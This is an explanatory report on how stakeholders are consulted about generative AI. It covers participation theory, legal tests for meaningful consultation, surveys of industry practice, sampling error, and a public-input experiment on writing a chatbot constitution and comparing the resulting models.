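# Stakeholder consultation in generative AI: methods and limits

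## What is stakeholder consultation, and what makes it meaningful?

Stakeholder consultation means asking people for their views before someone else makes a decision that concerns them. Public authorities have done it for decades over roads, school closures and waste sites. In generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code, consultations are usually run by the developers that build models, the deployers that put them to use (such as banks or hospitals) or governments that want to regulate either. They may ask how a chatbot should answer political questions, what faults outsiders can find in an unreleased model, or whether a school should use generative AI at all.

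A stakeholder is a person or organisation that affects an AI system or is affected by it, whether or not they use it. *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), a guide for companies from the advisory group Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), identifies a smaller group of stakeholders, called rightsholders, whose own rights a product could directly affect. For example, a charity that advises benefit claimants is a stakeholder, while the claimants themselves are both stakeholders and rightsholders. Some rightsholders are affected non-users, people whose life or work a system changes although they do not use or buy it, such as an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator.

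Consultation is one kind of participation, a term that covers any involvement of outsiders in a decision, from hearing about it to deciding jointly. Usage varies, though. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) lists more than 100 named methods and sorts them by the direction in which information flows. In communication, information goes from the sponsor to the public, while in consultation it goes from the public to the sponsor, in a process the sponsor started and with no formal dialogue. The paper keeps "participation" for exchanges in which both sides talk and may change their minds, and uses "engagement" for all three. Everyday use of "consultation" is looser and often includes workshops where people argue with staff. In both senses, whoever asks for input still makes the decision.

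### Polls, user research and bargaining

An opinion poll and a consultation may use the same questionnaire, but a poll only has to measure what a population thinks, while a consultation is meant to inform a decision. The consulting body tells people what it has to decide and should consider their replies. Respondents therefore need to know what the choices are. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a 1969 article on American housing and anti-poverty programmes, Arnstein described surveys in which poor mothers put playgrounds for small children at the top of their wish lists. Most of them didn't know what else was possible and assumed that a small request had the best chance. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Although the surveys recorded the mothers' answers correctly, planners could learn little from them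 about what the mothers would have chosen had they known their options.

User research is more familiar to technology companies, and easier to mistake for consultation. *Guidance for Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, distinguishes the two by who takes part and when. User researchers recruit existing or likely customers, tend to look for the average one, and often arrive when the design is mostly fixed. They learn whether people can use the product, but seldom whether people want it to exist. Still, BSR recommends existing user research as the most feasible way to hear from people about individual products at scale. That is sensible advice for a company with hundreds of features, but it leaves out affected non-users, since nobody recruits them for user studies.

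In bargaining, each side can withhold something the other wants. A trade union can refuse to sign and a publisher can refuse to license its archive, so neither side can settle the matter alone. People who answer a consultation have no such power. If whoever consulted them ignores their answers, they can complain, go to the newspapers or, where a law created a duty to consult, go to court.

### Arnstein's ladder

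Before writing the article, Arnstein was chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. Officials there used the word "participation" for arrangements that had almost nothing in common. Her ladder ranks them by how much power citizens have over the result.

The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. In manipulation, officials put people on committees to use their names. Arnstein's example is a neighbourhood council that signs a proposal for a new service centre and learns after the opening that the centre only refers people to the existing agencies across town. In therapy, the organisers treat the participants as the problem. In one Pennsylvania case, a baby died after a hospital doctor sent it home. The father complained to the local agency's board, which invited him to child-care classes.

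Arnstein calls the next three rungs tokenism. On the third, informing, information flows only from officials to citizens. For example, Black representatives in Providence, Rhode Island, noticed that four of six planned playgrounds would go to the white half of the neighbourhood. An official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the representatives gave in. The fourth rung is consultation. On the fifth, placation, a few citizens get seats or an advisory role, but the authorities keep the right to judge their advice. Most Model Cities programmes were on this rung or lower.

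Citizens hold real power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, the sixth rung, both sides negotiate and neither can change the rules alone. Philadelphia residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application, rewrote the part about their role, and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their organisation. Delegated power, the seventh rung, gives citizens a majority or a veto. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven, Connecticut, held eleven of twenty-one seats and controlled $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. Under citizen control, the eighth rung, residents run the programme themselves. No Model City reached it, because city councils kept final approval.

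Arnstein ranks consultation as low as fourth because nothing obliges the powerful to act on what they hear. Before the New Haven residents won their majority, an official told 300 of them that their meeting was an example of "participation in planning", then asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. Arnstein says that people who attend such meetings have "participated in participation". She also describes a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed lessons in shopping. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein considers consultation a sham only when it is all that people get.

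Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies. Neither the powerless nor the powerful are a single bloc, the real world might have 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out obstacles such as racism and distrust. A more important weakness for this report is that the ladder ranks participation by power alone, so a survey that prevents a serious mistake ranks below a joint committee that achieves nothing. Rowe and Frewer hold that communication, consultation and dialogue have different aims and need different criteria of success. That seems right. The ladder works well for finding out who decides, but it is a poor way to judge whether consulting people was useful.

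### Three reasons to ask, and three tests

How to judge whether a consultation is meaningful depends on why it is held. The standard reasons come from Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) described a mismatch between the influence people expected over technical decisions and the influence institutions gave them. A 1990 article by Fiorino, summarised in Kiss's *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (2014), gave three reasons for involving the public. The substantive reason is that lay people's judgments about risk can be as sound as those of experts, or sounder, because lay people notice problems and solutions that specialists miss because of their training. The instrumental reason is that decisions made with the public gain legitimacy and turn out better. The normative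 reason is that rule by experts alone does not fit with democracy, so people are entitled to a say even if they add no new facts and end up no happier.

*Inserting the Public into Science* (Douglas, 2005) turns each reason for consultation into a standard for evaluating it. The substantive standard is whether the decision drew on information it would otherwise have lacked. The instrumental standard is whether people accept the decision in practice. The normative standard is democratic legitimacy, which in practice often means checking whether the process was fair and whether the public had any actual influence. These categories overlap somewhat, because "legitimate" can mean that people do accept a decision or that they ought to. Kiss places legitimacy under the instrumental reason, while Douglas places it under the normative one.

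A consultation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A company may win acceptance by adopting and publicising two cosmetic suggestions while learning nothing, whereas a consultation that uncovers a serious fault improves the decision but may well hurt the company's reputation. Partnership on AI lists the motives it expects inside firms, including a better product, a larger market share, good publicity and staff members' sense of duty, and a team that reports "success" may have any of these in mind. An organisation ought therefore to say beforehand which test it wants to pass. Evidence on how to pass them was thin for a long time. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report on how American agencies assess hazards, found little systematic knowledge of what works. The report was more definite that asking for comments after most of the decision has been made fails and breeds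 resentment.

### How a generative model is made, and what there is to ask about

Consulting people before most of the work is done requires knowing when decisions are made. A developer first chooses a purpose and collects a vast amount of text, images or code. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of this material until it can plausibly continue almost any text. People could have views at this stage on which languages to include, whether to use work whose makers object, and what personal information to remove. In post-training, human ratings, rules and examples shape how the model behaves. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers often put the rules in a behaviour specification, a statement of how the model should act. The open questions are what the model should refuse, how it should handle contested subjects, and whose ratings count. The developer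 then tests the model, partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. Someone has to choose which harms to look for and how bad a result must be to delay the release. At release, the developer decides who gets access and with what safeguards. A deployer then gives the model instructions, connects it to its own documents and chooses the tasks. After that, both the developer and the deployer handle complaints, make changes and occasionally withdraw the system.

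Many of these choices involve ethical judgments, though they look purely technical. For example, developers must decide when a chatbot should refuse a medical question. A low threshold for refusal can turn away a worried parent, but raising it too far can give someone dangerous instructions. Douglas argued that in science used for policy, choosing which error to avoid is an ethical judgment, that experts usually make it out of public view, and that citizens' values should inform it. Setting a refusal threshold involves the same kind of judgment, and people don't need to understand machine learning to say which mistake would hurt them more.

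General-purpose models make consultation harder because they have many possible uses, most of them unknown when training begins. A developer who consults people early can ask about broad rules but cannot identify everyone the model will affect. A deployer can identify all or nearly all of the people affected by its use of the model, but it gets involved too late to change the training data.

### Criteria for "meaningful"

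Four sets of criteria for meaningful consultation come up repeatedly, three from business and human rights and one from the English courts.

*Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, is the most detailed account of meaningful consultation. More than 300 people and groups contributed to the framework, and the 2025 revision was made with large language models in mind. Its three elements are a shared purpose that goes beyond the organiser's own interest, a trustworthy process, and visible impact. A trustworthy process requires inclusion, openness, fairness, respect, integrity and competence. Visible impact means that the involvement contributes significantly to the decision or changes how the organisation, product or service is governed, and that the organiser explains where other priorities prevailed. The City of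 Amsterdam tried the framework in 2023–2024 on "scan bikes", which carry image recognition through public spaces. A citizen panel recommended lights and recognisable stickers so that people could see the bikes coming, and the city added them. The impact was visible but modest, since it concerned the bikes' appearance and not whether they should be used at all.

Partnership on AI's *Summary Guidance and Cautions* argues that participation is not good in itself. Participants may feel pressure to be nice, and companies have used such exercises to legitimise harmful practices, which is known as participation-washing. The guidance therefore advises organisers to decide internally how much participants can change before recruiting anyone, and to tell participants afterwards which of their suggestions will and will not be adopted. It also calls for a procedure for withdrawing from a project if participants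 identify clear harm, and says consultation should not be used to improve a product that is inherently harmful.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to all companies. As BSR explains, companies should engage with the people they may affect when they assess their impact, check whether their remedies work, and design ways to put harm right. If they cannot reach those people directly, they should consult reasonable substitutes such as independent experts and civil society organisations. BSR uses the OECD's description of "meaningful" engagement as ongoing, two-way communication in good faith that often comes before the business decision.

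The Gunning principles are older and much shorter. In a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent, the judge accepted four requirements that the barrister Stephen Sedley had put forward. The authority must consult while its proposals are still formative, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow enough time for one, and conscientiously consider the responses before it decides. The UK Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, in a case with some bearing on AI in public services. After central government cut the funding for council tax relief, Haringey, another London borough, consulted residents on passing the loss on to claimants. It did not mention that it could instead raise the tax, trim other services or use its reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful because people could not respond sensibly without being told about these alternatives.

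All four agree that the organiser must consult people before the decision is settled and take their answers seriously. They disagree about whether the answers have to change anything. Under Gunning, an authority that considers every reply carefully may still lawfully reject them all. BSR similarly uses "meaningful" mostly to describe the process, and "effective" for engagement that also leaves both sides satisfied with what it achieved. ECNL and SocietyInside, however, want to move beyond consultation that gives stakeholders no control over the outcome, and would like them to share ownership of a system at every stage. The most workable position is probably that the answers must have been able to change the decision. Consultation can then be meaningful even if the organiser rejects the answers, provided it argues its reasons well. An outsider can check whether the answers could have mattered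 by comparing what the organiser wrote down before the replies came in with what it decided afterwards.

The Gunning principles and the framework from ECNL and SocietyInside also differ on when consultation should start. Under the Gunning principles, people comment on an existing proposal. ECNL and SocietyInside would start before there is one, by asking whether anybody needs the system, and they acknowledge the drawback. When ECNL worked with the chat platform Discord on its safety models, starting at the design stage gave outsiders more influence, but there was less concrete information to show them. It is hard to consult people while a proposal is still formative and also give them full information, so the usual solution is to consult twice.

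Courts enforce only the Gunning principles. A judge can quash a decision if the public body consulted badly, whereas a company that falls short of the other three sets mostly risks embarrassment, unless some separate law applies.

### An invented example: a chatbot for benefit claimants

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing and disability benefits. It buys access to a general-purpose model and plans to connect the model to the city's rule books.

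In the tokenistic version, the city signs the contract in March and opens an online survey in May, for two weeks, in one language, on the website that the chatbot will replace. It asks residents whether round-the-clock help would be useful and what to name the assistant. It receives 1,400 replies, 78 per cent of them favourable, announces that residents have shaped the service, and launches it in June. By Gunning's standards the consultation fails from the start, because only the name was still undecided. The city also never mentions the alternative of hiring more telephone staff. Claimants without internet access cannot reply, and the survey gives respondents no way to oppose the chatbot.

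In the other version, the city starts consulting before it invites bids. It explains that national law sets the benefit rates and that the budget is fixed, but that other questions are still open: whether to have a chatbot or more staff, what the chatbot may answer, when it must hand over to a human, and whether fraud investigators may read the conversations. A local advice charity runs sessions with claimants, with carers who claim on someone else's behalf, and with the caseworkers who will have to correct the mistakes. Others can respond by telephone or on paper. Twelve weeks later, the city returns with a prototype and shows people some of its answers, including wrong ones.

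Claimants turn out to fear a confident wrong answer far more than an unhelpful one, because it can leave them with an overpayment to repay. Caseworkers point out that the rule book omits exceptions they apply every day. So the city limits the chatbot to explaining rules and forms, sends every question about a person's own entitlement to a member of staff, and bars investigators from accessing the conversations. It rejects a demand to keep all its service counters open, citing the cost, and publishes all the requests and its replies. Six months after launch, it asks the same people what has gone wrong.

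The second version does well on the substantive test, because the city learned about the overpayments and the exceptions. It arguably meets the normative test too. Acceptance is harder to predict, because the people who wanted the counters may stay angry. But both versions are on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, since the city could have ignored everything it heard in either one. To reach a higher rung, the city would have to give the claimants a power it could not take back on its own, such as a binding vote on whether the chatbot may ever assess a claim.

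## Who is affected by a generative AI system, and who is asked?

The city in the benefits example could work out whom to ask because it had the claimants' addresses, it employed the caseworkers, and a local charity knew many of the carers. The developer of the general-purpose model behind the chatbot has no such records or contacts, and many of the people its model affects have never dealt with the company.

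Users are the easiest group to find, because most of them have accounts. A model also affects people who appear in its outputs, such as a man whom a chatbot wrongly describes to his new employer as a convicted thief. People ranging from novelists to those who once answered a question on a forum wrote the material the model was trained on. Data workers rate its answers and label examples, typically as contractors or for a fee per task. Translators' and call-centre workers' tasks change, whether or not they use the model themselves. People who live near a data centre share its power grid and water supply. One person can belong to several groups. For example, a journalist may use a chatbot at work, find her own articles in its training data and worry about her job.

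Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. Organisers of participatory projects have mostly looked for more obvious participants, such as parents and social workers for a child welfare algorithm. Secondary stakeholders have often had to raise their concerns themselves. Hollywood writers went on strike over the threat to their jobs. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit made more than 8,000 forums private, which Ajmani and colleagues describe as a protest against the company's data deals with AI firms. People whose posts became training data had at most accepted a website's terms of service, which is hardly informed consent.

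### Why the list stays open

Even a system with a single purpose affects more people than its designers first think of. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants. The people affected include the applicants, as well as their families and dependants, who may suffer financially or emotionally when the tool rejects someone.

The people affected by a general-purpose model vary with each use, unlike those affected by a system built for one task. The same model can screen job applicants for one customer, draft eviction letters for another and tutor children for a third, and each use also affects different relatives, colleagues and bystanders. The developer cannot foresee all these people, and identifying those whose past posts went into the model is just as hard. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) quotes an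 employee of a large AI company who asked how people could have known that something they posted in 2007 would end up in a model over a decade later.

The management scholar Freeman introduced a broad definition of a stakeholder in 1984. Ajmani and colleagues wonder whether it makes everyone a stakeholder in an AI system that is open to the public. It probably does, so an organiser can't use it to decide whom to invite. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) suggests considering who has little voice in the design, who is most likely to be harmed, now or later, and who may benefit in ways nobody intended, but it offers no formula for choosing among them. The developer of a general-purpose model mostly has to guess who these people are.

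### Consulting one field at a time

One option is to stop asking people about the model as a whole. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews how outsiders had been able to influence foundation models (general-purpose models). It covers paid ratings of answers, public input into rules (including exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic), red-teaming, and projects with particular groups, such as people working in maternal health. Nearly all of this was consultation or, at best, discussion of particular design choices. Participants had little say over whether to build the model, what else to train it on or how to deploy it.

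Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. The first is that a few companies control the models and have little reason to share that control. They answer mainly to shareholders, and a community advisory board may criticise them in public. The second is that the models are meant to work everywhere, while people know most about their own surroundings. A high-school teacher could say a good deal about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but to say whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions", she must first imagine a case in which the choice would make a difference.

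The proposal therefore adds two layers above the foundation. The "subfloor" serves a whole field, such as health care or journalism. Unions, charities, local governments or similar bodies would own it, and it could include shared data, adapted models, audits and rules. The "surface" is a single application, which the people concerned could also reject. In the clinical example, patient organisations pool recordings of different dialects and accents and use them to adapt a speech-recognition model that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A single clinic would have too few recordings to do this alone, and the developer of the foundation model would not know which mistakes matter in an examination room. Each clinic then discusses with its own patients and staff whether to use the adapted model. In the financial example, cardholders report wrongly declined payments through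 hotlines and spot checks, and working groups attached to an industry standards body pass the patterns on to banks.

Those cases are hypothetical. The most thorough trial so far was in American journalism, and was run largely by the proposal's own supporters. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) planned to build a working demonstration of a journalist-led language model using newsrooms' own data, but soon decided that they first had to find out what would make newsrooms invest in one or cooperate on it. They interviewed 20 reporters, editors, executives, labour organisers and others, and showed them an invitation to join a fictional "Newsroom Tooling Alliance". Interviewees described pressure to produce more with less money, and were torn between working with technology companies and resisting them. Large and small newsrooms also had different incentives.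 Tech Policy Press' *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism* quotes a respondent who resented that *The New York Times* could make a deal with OpenAI while his own work was taken: "I'm a businessman, but I have no bargaining power."

In April 2026 several of the same researchers brought about 40 journalists, technologists and organisers together at Brown University. According to the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign's *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026), participants broadly agreed that AI should not write stories for readers but could help with chores such as searching large data releases. They were less sure where research ends and writing begins. A model owned by newsrooms was a longer-term aim. The more realistic option was LibreChat, an open-source chat program that a newsroom can connect to its own archive and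 to an existing model. The most concrete gains came through union bargaining rather than consultation. The president of the NewsGuild, a media union, reported that it had won AI provisions in 67 collective agreements.

The trial suggests that people in one field can say fairly precisely what they want from AI, but it gives much less reason to expect competing organisations to build and own something together. Journalism may be an unusually hard case, because the industry is short of money and divided over whether to sell its archives. *Participatory AI* (2025), on the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with the people who use it, gives a more hopeful example from education, where students' annotations directly shaped a specialised model. In creative work, however, the same study describes general-purpose models adapted with minimal involvement from practitioners, and argues that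 practitioners need unions and professional associations to keep any influence.

A wider count also fits the idea of a ceiling. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory projects involving AI of all kinds. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they took part in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. The catalogue is incomplete. Mushkani searched mainly English- and German-language websites, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe.

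Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal's three layers make it less clear who is responsible for harm. They also acknowledge that a subfloor with a very broad remit, such as the whole English language, could become as centralised as the companies it was meant to balance, and that disadvantaged people may not have the time to take part.

Consulting by field also leaves some people out. The journalism example covers authors, at least those whose publishers would license their archives collectively. But people living next to a data centre belong to no field of use, since the noise and the demand for water are the same whatever the model is used for. They should be consulted when the site is planned. Decisions about training data or release affect every field at once, so someone still has to raise them with the developer.

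### Whom companies involve

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the reasons official guidance gives for involving stakeholders with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO, Amnesty International and the White House, but excluded company documents. They found five aims for involving stakeholders. Then they surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and estimated how far current practice serves each aim.

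| Aim of involving stakeholders | Organisations that encourage it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shift decision power towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understand the social and technical setting of a system | 26 | Medium, for a narrow set of stakeholders |
| Anticipate risks | 22 | Medium, for a narrow set of stakeholders |
| Increase public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
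| Allow public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, mostly for legal compliance |

Most of the survey's questions were about one particular system that the respondent had worked on, which makes the answers more trustworthy than general statements of good intentions. Among outsiders, practitioners most often involved typical end users (58 per cent) and experts in the relevant field (23 per cent). Although 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, only 4 per cent had involved the public. Similarly, 32 per cent said their system affected non-users, but 11 per cent had involved them.

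These percentages cover the whole sample, but involvement was also low among respondents who expected their system to affect these groups. Of the 37 who said their system affected the public, three had involved the public, and of the 42 who said it affected non-users, six had involved them. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that expectation and involvement were independent. That conclusion goes too far and is less reliable than the finding that involvement was low, because with only three and six people to count, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

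The motives were mostly commercial. Practitioners wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58 per cent) and concerns (52 per cent), make the system easier to use (48 per cent) or meet customers' expectations (41 per cent). Only 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people the system affected, and 14 per cent wanted to increase public trust. Legal requirements motivated 28 per cent, who on average ranked them as their second most important reason. The law also seems to influence who takes part. Legal or compliance teams were involved in 59 per cent of the projects for regulated industries and 29 per cent of the others. Affected non-users were also involved more often in regulated industries (17 against 5 per cent), but that difference was not significant after Kallina and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

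Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement happened at later stages. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 per cent) and testing usability (41 per cent), which both require something to test. Management or a customer normally set the system's objective. None of the interviewees had worked it out together with future users or affected non-users, but three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

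In the survey, 44 per cent of respondents said the development team decides how far to involve stakeholders, 35 per cent named senior executives and 35 per cent the legal department. Only 14 per cent named staff responsible for ethics, and 9 per cent named user researchers. So the people who decide whom to consult are often those whose plans the findings might disrupt. Seven interviewees said that findings could clash with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues, and eight said they could conflict with commercial interests. One interviewee had found serious risks for a vulnerable group, but management was interested only in the possible damage to the company's reputation.

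These numbers do not measure how the developers of large generative models behave. The survey covered AI systems in general, and about two thirds of them were for use inside an organisation. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they selected people with related skills, such as coding, and asked about AI experience in the survey. Of the respondents, 84 per cent lived in Europe, 82 per cent were men, and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it. If so, the true figures may be lower.

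### Inside the laboratories, before the public exercises

The best account of the obstacles at commercial AI laboratories is an older study by Groves and colleagues, who interviewed nine people working at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet run its public exercises on how a model should behave, so the interviews show where the industry started.

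The employees liked the idea of public participation but could describe few examples from their own companies. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually chose experts over members of the public. Participation took time and money, few staff had the skills for it, and nobody was clearly in charge of it. Some employees feared exploiting the people they consulted. One had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Publishing the results could reveal methods the company considered proprietary or make it look bad, so teams had little chance to learn from one another.

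Consultation was harder when it concerned general-purpose models. Employees who worked on a specific product said that the product gave conversations a focus. Another employee, who had asked members of the public about AI models at a high level, recalled that the session lacked focus and that the company did not find it useful. Suresh and colleagues later described the same difficulty as a mismatch between local knowledge and universal models.

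Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in participation. If even they could name few projects, few probably existed, although some may have left projects out to protect their employers' secrets.

### How organisers choose the people

Once an organiser has decided which groups to consult, it still has to find individuals. The cheapest method is an open call, which lets anyone reply. Respondents can raise issues the organiser never thought of, and the method suits people who know they have something to lose, such as the creators who answered the British government's consultation on copyright and AI. It misses people who never hear about it, don't have time to reply, don't read the language or don't yet know that a system affects them.

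In a quota sample, the organiser recruits until the group matches the population on chosen traits, such as age, sex and region. This prevents the most obvious imbalances, but not those in traits the organiser left out. A sample from a paid online panel can have the right number of women over 65 but hardly anyone who avoids the internet, and people who avoid it may well have different views on chatbots.

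Random selection gives everyone on a list a known chance of being invited. It is the only method that supports a calculated margin of error, but it requires a list, and no list covers everyone a widely used model affects. It also misses people who decline the invitation and selects very few members of small groups.

Civil society organisations can speak for people who would never answer a survey, and they often know about problems that individuals see only once. But their staff may have different priorities from their members, and people without an organisation have nobody to represent them. The choice of representative matters even in an organised field such as journalism, where a national newspaper, a local website and a union would each give a different account of what the field needs.

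Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, argue that developers rely too much on representative samples, in which larger groups can outvote a small one. They suggest consulting chosen representatives of particular communities instead, and tried working with one such community in an informal session with teachers in Kolkata. The teachers had ChatGPT write quiz questions. Moats and Ganguly expected complaints about Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind that sentence. One of them worried instead that if teachers across the country got similar questions, students would learn to predict them. The session cannot show how common that worry is, because it involved only a handful of teachers whom the researchers found through personal contacts. But a questionnaire written beforehand would probably have asked about Western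 examples rather than predictable questions.

### What a sample of 1,000 can tell a developer

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 randomly selected adults whether a chatbot should refuse questions about doses of medicine, and 60 per cent say yes. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of respondents. The 0.25 comes from assuming an even split of opinion, which gives the widest margin, and the 1.96 means the true figure should fall within the margin in about 95 of 100 such surveys. For 1,000 respondents the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so the developer can be fairly confident that between 57 and 63 per cent of all adults would say yes.

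Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 have a long-term illness and take several medicines a day for it, and that 60 per cent of them also say yes. For 50 people the margin is about 14 points, so the true figure for this group could be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. The developer can't tell whether most of them want the refusals, although they are among those the decision affects most. To reduce the group's margin to 3 points by enlarging the general sample, the developer would have to survey about 20,000 people. It is cheaper to recruit extra patients on purpose and give each of them less weight in the overall result.

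The formula accounts only for error from random selection. If half of the people selected refuse to answer, and they differ from those who answer, the real error may be much larger than 3 points.

The margin-of-error formula does not apply to a self-selected sample, because chance did not decide who answered. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's ten million adults support the refusals and the rest oppose them, but opponents care more, so 5 per cent of them reply to an open call, compared with 1 per cent of supporters. There would be 60,000 replies in favour and 200,000 against, and support would appear to be 23 per cent. The formula would give a margin of about 0.2 percentage points, although the estimate would be wrong by 37 points.

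## How have developers asked the public how a model should behave?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each recruited about 1,000 people to say how a chatbot should behave. The companies needed wording for a behaviour specification, or material for training. In 2023 Anthropic had participants write rules and vote on them. In 2025 OpenAI had its participants rank finished answers and worked out the rules itself. In 2026 Anthropic described conversations with clergy and scholars, but it reported no vote or ranking. Meta has used forums in which people deliberate before they answer.

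Developers can consult the public more easily when they have written down their model's rules. If a model learns only from raters' choices between pairs of answers, the values behind those choices stay hidden in thousands of separate judgments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can more easily understand and debate a written list of principles. Anthropic calls its list a constitution and uses it in a training method called Constitutional AI. The model writes two responses to a request, an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, and further training makes responses of that kind more likely. A developer can therefore change how the model behaves by changing the list.

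### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, gathered a list of principles for a model's behaviour from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used a survey company to recruit 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the company's tools did not track it. Candidates also had to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.

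Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That assumption looks weak, because far fewer people had presumably both read about AI and talked about it as recently as the filter required. The filter removed people who took no interest in AI but might still lose work to it.

Participants saw a web page that asked them to help pick rules for a new chatbot. The page used a modified version of Polis, a platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss the statements with one another and saw no examples of a model following or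 breaking a rule.

The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think these are unlikely to have made much difference, because people eventually voted on 275 statements and mainly the earliest voters would have seen the original 21. But several of the 21 are in the final document almost word for word, including at least three from Anthropic's constitution: the rules against threatening or aggressive answers, against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, and against acting in ways that might threaten humanity. Participants did vote for these rules, but the public's text probably resembles Anthropic's more than it would have if the organisers had supplied no statements.

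The organisers cut 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution could not achieve. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The suggestion would be harder to dismiss now, since OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec (2025), has rules for assistants that send emails and spend money. One of its examples treats contacting the police for a frightened user as overstepping.

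The votes revealed two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers ranked each statement by a score that is high only if both groups tend to agree with it. They set the cutoff so that the public's constitution contained 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's. This made the two easier to compare, but the number was not based on how many rules the public wanted.

Finally, the organisers merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between responses. For example, participants had asked, in three separate statements, for AI to be accessible, flexible or understanding towards disabled people. The organisers combined these into one principle, under which the model should prefer the response that best shows all these qualities.

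### How the public's model compared

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution, and kept everything else identical. By a rough count, half of the concepts in the two texts overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. More than half of the public's principles described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid. Anthropic had also borrowed from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the public mostly wrote its own principles.

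The two models were about equally capable:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

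Elo scores, which come from chess, turn the results of paired comparisons into points. On the usual scale, a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, and few users would notice it. (They label the row "harmfulness" in their own table, but treat the higher score as the better one in the text.)

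The models differed more in social bias. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a test that measures how much a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may be the reason. That is plausible but unproven, because they trained only one model on each constitution and didn't directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

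On contested subjects, the public's model was sometimes more willing to answer than the other model and sometimes less. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the scientific consensus that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On survey questions about politics, however, the public's model apparently declined more often, so its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group. Both results fit the public's emphasis on objectivity, which favours stating the evidence where there is some and staying out of matters of opinion.

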